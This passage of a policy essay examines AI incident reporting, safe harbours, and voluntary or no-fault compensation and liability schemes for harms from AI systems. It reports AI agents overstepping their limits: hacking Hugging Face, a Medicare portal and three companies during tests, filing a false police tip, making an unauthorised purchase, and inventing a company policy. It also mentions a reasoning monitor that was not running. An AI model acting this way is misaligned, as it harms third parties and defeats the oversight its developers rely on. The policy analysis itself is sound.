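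Even a binding rule would depend on staff recognising a near miss. OpenAI's staff looked at the June alert and decided the test could go on, and they might just as easily have decided there was nothing to report. A rule with specific triggers, such as any unauthorised internet access during a test, would leave less room for judgement but produce more reports of trivial events.

GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. METR and Redwood Research had OpenAI's cooperation, but they examined the models' behaviour. Nguyen and her co-authors note that they left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went and whether the company's own investigation was adequate. The US National Transportation Safety Board doesn't need a company's agreement to investigate questions like these. GovAI also recommends that developers preserve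 specified data, because an investigator who arrives weeks later can do little without the logs.

The third proposal is to encourage candid, early reports by piloting safe harbours, which are rules that protect those who report from some penalties. A safe harbour could waive fines, keep the report itself out of evidence, or stop prosecutors from using it. Waiving fines would not harm victims, but keeping the report out of evidence would make it harder for them to prove a claim, unless they could still obtain the underlying logs.

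A safe harbour also works better if the body that receives the reports can't punish anyone, as with the confidential system that NASA runs for pilots. The task force hasn't separated reporting from enforcement as clearly. According to EconoTimes, it has one subcommittee for incident reporting and another for law enforcement. A developer's lawyer would want to know what information the two share before recommending a full report.

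GovAI's remaining recommendations are to require more reliable identification of which agent did what, and to make developers plan and carry out fixes, with the lessons shared across the industry. The second would help most with AI incidents that hurt nobody and so lead to no payment or settlement.

### Does fear of liability hold reports back?

The November advice is based on the assumption that companies would report more if they faced less legal risk. The incidents of 2026 only partly support this.

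Much of the delay in reporting came before the companies had noticed the incidents. Anthropic took about two months to spot the false police tip, then told the police within a couple of weeks. OpenAI took nine days to notice the break-in at Hugging Face, then at most two more to notify Hugging Face. A promise of leniency would not directly have helped either company notice sooner.

Fear of liability could still slow detection if a company avoids looking for problems it doesn't want on record. OpenAI has software that reads its models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, and says the current version would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. The company wasn't running the software on these tests. That seems more likely to have been an oversight than deliberate avoidance, because OpenAI was already using the software on many training runs and on most of its staff's use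 of coding agents.

Both companies also published before any agency had offered relief. Fortune (2026) observed in August that hacking another company is a felony when a person does it, and that nobody knew how the law would treat OpenAI's agents. OpenAI published its technical report anyway, and disclosed in it that its staff had seen warning signs in May. Anthropic reported visa applications that the government seems not to have traced to the company.

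Companies were more reluctant to disclose other incidents. After an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its investigation. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, writes that developers often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

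The speed of disclosure seems to depend partly on who already knows. OpenAI came forward within two days when Hugging Face had already published and called in law enforcement, but took a month in the Medicare case. Economic models of self-reporting predict this pattern, because a firm gains most from owning up when others are likely to find out anyway. The pattern doesn't show which consequence the firm wants to avoid, because a company worried about its reputation would behave the same way as one worried about lawsuits.

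Anthropic fits the pattern less well, but it had other reasons to be open. Members of Congress had been questioning it since August about earlier incidents, and it was preparing a public share sale. A company that hides bad news from investors can face much larger claims than a police department would bring over a false tip. OpenAI was also preparing a share sale, and Fortune gives this as one reason it spent so heavily on its investigation.

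The information companies leave out is better evidence for a chilling effect. In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, members of Congress complained that Anthropic, when asked about the earlier incidents, had not said whether anyone there or at Irregular, another company involved in the tests, had noticed unusual activity before 23 July. Lawyers would be especially careful with that question, because what staff knew and when is often central to a negligence claim. OpenAI did answer a similar question in its August report, so legal risk doesn't always prevent disclosure.

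OpenAI's experience may make the next company more cautious about disclosing an incident. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are now investigating the Hugging Face incident, and critics have used the company's own report against it. Federal relief would protect a company from only some of these bodies. It would also do little for the employees who see the warning signs first. Nguyen and her co-authors write that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, they may make other staff hesitate to report the next near miss.

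## How an AI developer could pay without conceding defect

The reporting rules of 2026 mostly leave developers to decide whether and how to compensate people their systems have harmed, so a company that wants to pay has to write its own scheme. The company behind Cursor, a coding assistant, did something similar on a small scale in April 2025, after a bug kept logging users out. When they complained, a customer-service chatbot called Sam told them that company policy allowed only one device per subscription. Sam had made the policy up, and many customers cancelled. Cursor's chief executive apologised publicly, gave refunds and promised to label AI-generated replies (Haykel 2025, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*).

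The sums were small and nobody was hurt, so Cursor risked little by explaining itself. After a serious injury, the terms of a payment matter much more because they affect how many people sue, how much the developer pays and what others learn about the incident.

### Who qualifies

A scheme needs a trigger, meaning the event after which an AI developer will consider paying. The developer can avoid conceding a defect by paying when the records show that its system was involved and that someone suffered a listed kind of loss. Airlines similarly pay because a plane has crashed, whatever the cause. If the developer paid only after its engineers found a malfunction, the money would go to the cases where it is most likely to be at fault, but anyone who learned of a payment could infer the malfunction, so paying would concede the defect.

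The list can start short. Haykel suggests a pilot for AI agents that handle money, covering unauthorised transactions above a minimum size. In February 2025 OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without his permission, although OpenAI had built in a safeguard against such purchases. A log would show whether the user had approved the purchase, so nobody would need to decide whether the software was defective.

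The developer must also choose between waiting for claims and searching its logs for victims. Searching would find some people who don't know that an AI system was involved, and it would give the developer a first count of the harm. Waiting is cheaper, partly because searching would prompt claims that nobody would otherwise have made.

Causation is easy to prove for some harms and very hard to prove for others, such as suicide. If the scheme demands as much proof as a court would, it will be nearly as slow, but if it requires no proof of causation, anyone who had used the product before something went wrong could claim. The American vaccine injury programme takes a middle course by presuming that a vaccine caused an injury if the injury is listed in an official table and began within the time limit given there. A chatbot developer could similarly presume a link if a user took a harmful dose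 of a drug within a few days of asking the chatbot about that drug.

Under a rule like this, a developer will sometimes pay for harm that would have happened anyway. But the rule also protects the developer, because a payment made under a presumption is weak evidence of what caused a particular injury. Haykel proposes that courts use a different presumption. If an injury resulted from an agent's departure from published reliability methods or industry best practice, the developer would be presumed liable unless it proved otherwise. That would help plaintiffs, but a developer that paid voluntarily on the same basis would be conceding that its work was substandard.

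A court also considers the victim's own mistakes. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a plaintiff who is even 1% at fault generally recovers nothing. Haykel counts 33 states that bar recovery by plaintiffs whose share of the fault reaches about half, and 12 that only reduce the award in proportion. The *Post* reporter had logged Operator into his grocery account, and a developer could call that a mistake. A scheme that ignores such mistakes would pay some people who could never win in court. General Motors accepted this in its 2014 scheme for crashes caused by a faulty ignition switch, which disregarded drivers' own negligence.

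### How much, and in return for what

A flat sum is quick to pay and needs little paperwork, but it underpays those who lost most. A generous flat sum can also attract so many applicants that checking them takes years, as the Dutch government found. An assessed sum comes closer to the real loss and makes the developer look into what happened, but it takes months and requires questions like those that upset families after the MH370 and Air India crashes. A developer could make a modest flat payment within days, asking only for proof of identity and loss, and an assessed payment later.

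A release gives the developer certainty, and may make it willing to pay more. Congress wanted to give the airlines that certainty when it created a compensation fund within two weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and victims who claimed from the fund gave up their right to sue over the attacks. If the developer asks for no release, it can pay before anyone hires a lawyer or a court approves a child's settlement, and the recipient has less reason to distrust the offer. A scheme could therefore attach no conditions to the early payment and ask for a release only with the final one, after the recipient has had an explanation and independent legal advice. The American vaccine programme lets claimants turn down an award and sue instead, though not on every ground, and it pays most claimants' reasonable legal fees even if they lose.

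American courts usually deduct a defendant's own payments from any damages they award, but the offer letter should still state this, especially if the developer has described the money as a gesture of goodwill. A developer could waive the deduction on a small first payment, as Malaysia Airlines did with its $5,000 after MH17, to convince people that the money is unconditional.

The best argument for confidentiality is the victim's privacy. A family may not want neighbours to know how much it received or what a son told a chatbot. The developer also doesn't want the sum to become the starting point for the next negotiation. Neither reason requires the family to keep quiet about what the system did. The developer could promise to protect the family's privacy, ask it not to reveal the amount, and leave it free to discuss the facts with anyone, including regulators, journalists and other victims.

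### What each arrangement costs

Suppose a user has lost $400,000 and would have a 50% chance of recovering all of it in court, with a lawyer who takes a third of any award. The main arrangements compare as follows, leaving out the developer's own legal fees.

| | What the victim can expect | What the developer can expect to pay |
|---|---|---|
| The victim sues, with no earlier payment | $133,000 | $200,000 |
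| The developer pays $50,000 with an offset and no release, and the victim sues | $167,000 | $225,000 |
| The developer pays $50,000 with an offset and no release, and the victim doesn't sue | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| The developer pays $150,000 for a confidential release | $150,000 | $150,000 |

In the second row, the victim keeps the $50,000 whatever happens and has a 50% chance of winning the remaining $350,000, a third of which goes to the lawyer. The developer pays $50,000 and has a 50% chance of owing $350,000 more. On average, it pays $25,000 more than if it had made no early payment, because it doesn't get that payment back if it wins the case.

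The confidential release saves the developer $50,000 compared with a lawsuit and leaves the victim better off than suing would. A developer free to choose would prefer the release. The victim would gain even more by accepting the open payment and then suing, but the developer decides which offer to make.

The open payment can compete with the release only if it persuades enough people not to sue. If everyone in this position would otherwise sue, the developer's average cost is $50,000 plus $175,000 multiplied by the share who still do. The payment must therefore prevent about 43% of lawsuits to cost no more than the release. Adding $60,000 for the developer's legal costs in each lawsuit raises that figure to about 57%, because each remaining lawsuit then costs more. Lawsuits fell by 65% at Michigan's hospitals and by 47% at those in the Illinois programme. But those hospitals also explained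 their errors and admitted fault, so a developer that pays without doing either should expect a smaller effect.

Many injured people never sue. If only 30% would, a developer that offers nothing expects to pay $60,000 per victim, and one that buys a release from each person who threatens to sue expects to pay $45,000. Open payments to every victim cost at least $50,000 per victim, even if nobody sues. On these figures, open payments always cost more than releases, so a developer would need some other reason to choose them, such as its reputation or a legal duty.

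The release is cheap only when the victim doesn't yet have a lawyer. If a lawyer takes a third of any settlement, the victim would keep $100,000 of the $150,000, which is less than a lawsuit is worth. They would need $200,000, which is what the developer expects to lose in court. A company that wants cheap releases therefore has to reach victims early, and a rule requiring independent legal advice before anyone signs would make releases more expensive.

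The $50,000 saving comes from the release, not the confidentiality clause. The value of confidentiality depends on how many other people might sue if they knew. If publicity created a 25% chance of one more lawsuit like this one, confidentiality would be worth another $50,000. Legislators could therefore ban clauses that keep the facts confidential and still leave developers with much of their reason to settle.

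### The administrator, the regulator and the insurer

A developer that runs its own scheme can pay quickly and keep medical details within the company. But it also judges its own mistakes, as the Post Office did when its employees decided which postmasters were eligible. An outside administrator costs more and may be more generous than the company would like, but claimants have more reason to trust its decisions.

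The General Motors scheme shows that an administrator can also make facts public. GM let a lawyer, Kenneth Feinberg, decide the claims, set no limit on the total, and gave up any right to appeal. GM had linked its ignition switch to 13 deaths. Feinberg accepted claims for 124, and the company paid about $595 million. The public learned the scale of the harm even though people who accepted an award had to give up their right to sue. But GM had already recalled the cars and admitted the defect, so it had less to protect than a developer that denies one.

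A developer should notify a regulator of every incident, not just every payment, to avoid the problems of the National Practitioner Data Bank. Current proposals would rarely require this when only one person is harmed. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes a draft Great American AI Act that would require large developers to report safety incidents to federal and state regulators. The bill's safety plans concern catastrophic risks, so it probably wouldn't cover a single user's $400,000 loss.

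A developer that pays without conceding defect could still publish a register showing the date of each case, the product, the kind of harm and whether it paid, without names. It should keep the technical explanation out of the letter that offers the money, because the rules that stop a payment from being used as evidence of fault often don't cover an explanation attached to it.

Many liability insurance policies bar voluntary payments, which can prevent a compensation scheme from starting. Under the standard American general liability policy, a business that makes a voluntary payment for anything beyond first aid without the insurer's consent does so at its own expense. Insurers have good reason for this rule, because otherwise customers could give away the insurer's money. In the example, an insurer covering the whole loss would also refuse the open payment unless it expected fewer lawsuits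 as a result, and would favour the confidential release.

A developer can ask its insurer for consent case by case, which is slow, or pay from its own funds, which may still cause trouble if the insurer argues that the payment weakened its defence. A better solution is to negotiate an allowance for early payments when buying the policy. Insurers already offer something similar. The standard policy covers modest medical bills after an accident on the business's premises, regardless of fault, but that cover generally excludes injuries from products used elsewhere. AI policies are new enough that their terms may still be negotiable. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, notes that major insurers are piloting cover for losses from chatbots' errors.

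### Developer or deployer

The victim usually deals with the deployer and may never have heard of the developer. In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline refused the discount but offered him an ex gratia C$200 coupon, which he turned down. In February 2024, a British Columbia tribunal ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including what the chatbot wrote.

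If the deployer pays first, the victim has one obvious place to seek compensation, and the deployer can decide later whether to recover the money from the developer. But the deployer often can't tell why the model failed. Haykel argues that developers should bear more of the cost on economic grounds, because they control the design, the training data and the safety protocols, and so are often better placed to prevent harm. That argument is weaker when the deployer made the mistake. In December 2023 a Chevrolet dealership used ChatGPT for customer service with very little customisation, and one user got it to agree to sell a $70,000 car for $1.

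The two firms could agree in advance that the deployer pays the first instalment, the developer pays an agreed share of the rest, and each tells the other about incidents. Otherwise, the deployer would know about the harm and the developer might know the cause, but neither would have a full account of the incident. The contract should also settle how the deployer recovers what it paid.

### Does voluntary payment weaken deterrence?

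Critics of voluntary payment can argue that it weakens a developer's incentive to prevent harm by making harm cheaper. Defenders can reply that an offset preserves deterrence, because the victim can still sue for whatever the payment didn't cover. In the example, a developer that pays $50,000 and is then sued expects to lose $225,000 in total, compared with $200,000 without the payment.

That reply works only for victims who go on to sue. When the open payment prevents enough lawsuits to match the confidential release, the developer pays an average of $150,000 for an injury that would have cost it $200,000, so its incentive to prevent the injury falls by a quarter. Voluntary payment therefore weakens deterrence when the developer pays only those who threaten to sue. But if most victims would never have sued, seeking them out and paying them strengthens deterrence. If the payment halves the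 share who sue from 30% to 15%, for example, the developer pays about $76,000 per victim instead of $60,000.

### No-fault schemes

A government could set up a no-fault fund instead. Tran, in *Who Foots the Bill?*, proposes a state-backed fund for harm done in regulatory sandboxes, where firms test products under official supervision with some rules relaxed. In the EU's sandboxes, firms remain fully liable to outsiders for the harm they cause, but regulators can waive fines for firms that follow their guidance. Utah's programme expressly excludes state liability.

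Tran argues that a state that designs and supervises a test shares responsibility for the results. Victims will also struggle to prove fault if the regulator had relaxed the rule the firm would otherwise have broken, and small firms, especially in poorer countries, may be unable to pay. The model is vaccine compensation in the United States, where lawsuits over the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine had left a single manufacturer by 1984. Congress created a no-fault programme two years later, which has paid more than $4 billion, according to Haykel.

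Tran also suggests that firms may be more forthcoming about incidents if they know that a fair system will compensate the victims, which is the candour hypothesis with the state paying. Tran offers arguments for this but no data, and acknowledges that there is no clear evidence yet that existing liability rules have held back AI innovation. The American vaccine law, by contrast, requires health workers to report certain reactions to the government whether or not anyone claims compensation.

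The obvious objection, which Tran's 2026 paper also raises, is that taxpayers would be underwriting private companies, many of whose AI products don't clearly benefit the public as vaccines do. A levy on developers would address this, just as a tax on each dose already funds the American vaccine programme. But nobody has enough data on AI harm to set the levy, and if joining is voluntary, the safest developers may stay out to avoid subsidising the others. Haykel proposes collecting the data through an incident reporting programme and starting with pilots in narrow fields. Compulsory membership would prevent the safest developers from staying out.

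Moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays, is a harder problem in a sandbox, where regulators may already have waived the fines. Tran replies that deterrence and compensation are separate goals and that other penalties can deter. Haykel's hybrid seems a stronger answer. The American Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays victims when the polluter can't or won't, then pursues the polluter for the money. Even if it worked this way, Tran's fund would not cover incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a company's own tests.

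### A fund for victims of automated vehicles

Self-driving cars are an easier place to start because crashes are visible and most countries already require motor insurance. In 2020 an expert group advising the European Commission recommended fair and effective ways to compensate victims of automated vehicles, possibly through new insurance systems. EU countries must already have a body that pays people injured by uninsured or unidentified vehicles. In Germany, this body is a fund that motor insurers pay into according to the number and type of vehicles they cover. Britain has gone further with the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the insurer pay the victim if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

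The EU could extend this idea to deaths and injuries from any high-risk AI system, with developers contributing to the fund. The fund could pay quickly because it wouldn't ask whether the system was defective, but this might leave the cause of the failure unknown. If the fund can recover its costs from the developer, it has a reason to investigate, and after a few hundred claims about one system it would see patterns that a single family couldn't. The fund and the developer could still settle confidentially, so the law would have to require the fund to publish what it learned.

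### Strict liability

Strict liability would change the value of a voluntary payment. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares it to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner is liable for any injuries it causes, whatever precautions the owner took. At a Senate hearing in September, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

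The bills in Congress mostly stop short of this:

- Senator Josh Hawley's plan would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill that he and Senator Chris Murphy introduced covers hacking by AI agents and provides for both civil and criminal liability (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).
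- The AI LEAD Act would allow product liability claims for defective design and failure to warn, among other grounds (Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*).

The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, according to Stanciuc's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026). Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, are preparing further bills on testing and liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

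Suppose strict liability raises the victim's chance of winning from 50% to 80%. Suing is then worth about $213,000 to the victim, and a release priced on the same basis as before costs $240,000. An open payment of $50,000 now costs the developer the same overall as the release if it prevents 32% of lawsuits, down from 43%. The developer still prefers the release if the payment prevents fewer, but the lower threshold makes the open payment more likely to be the better option.

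Tran objects that strict liability, which applies regardless of fault, is unjust because developers often can't foresee or control what their systems will do, and that it favours large companies that can absorb the losses. But tiger owners are strictly liable even though they can't fully control their animals, because the person who benefits from a risky activity should pay for the harm it does. The concern about small firms is more serious, and compulsory insurance would only partly address it. Kahn adds that strict liability might not work, might curtail open-source development, and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. The EU's exemption for non-commercial free software partly addresses the open-source problem.

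Florida's attorney general wants a law that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and monitorship on companies whose chatbots take part in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. These payments would be compulsory, so not ex gratia. A monitor might do more for disclosure than the money, because it could inspect the company's records whether or not the victims had settled.

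### Immunity in return for transparency

The opposite approach offers developers protection from lawsuits if they accept scrutiny. Haykel describes two bills from 2025. California's SB 813 would let private organisations, chartered by the state's attorney general, certify developers that pass safety audits. Certified developers would have a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The federal RISE Act would protect developers from claims over errors their products make when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use them, provided the developers publish documentation on matters such as training data and known failures. The text introduced in the U.S. Senate would still allow claims based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work.

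Haykel warns that certifiers competing for business might lower their standards, that audits can go out of date within months, and that the most dangerous developers may never apply. Safety science may also be too immature to justify taking away victims' right to sue. Haykel suggests a narrower liability shield, which could cap damages instead of abolishing them, or apply only to claims by customers who chose to use the product, so that bystanders could still sue.

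The RISE Act would require developers to document their products in general, so a developer could gain immunity without reporting on any particular accident. A developer with full immunity would have less to fear from explaining an accident, but it would have no financial reason to compensate the victim. Haykel suggests granting immunity only to developers that pass outside audits and join a no-fault compensation scheme for verified harm. Legislators who also wanted disclosure would have to add a duty to report each incident and withdraw immunity from any developer that hid one.
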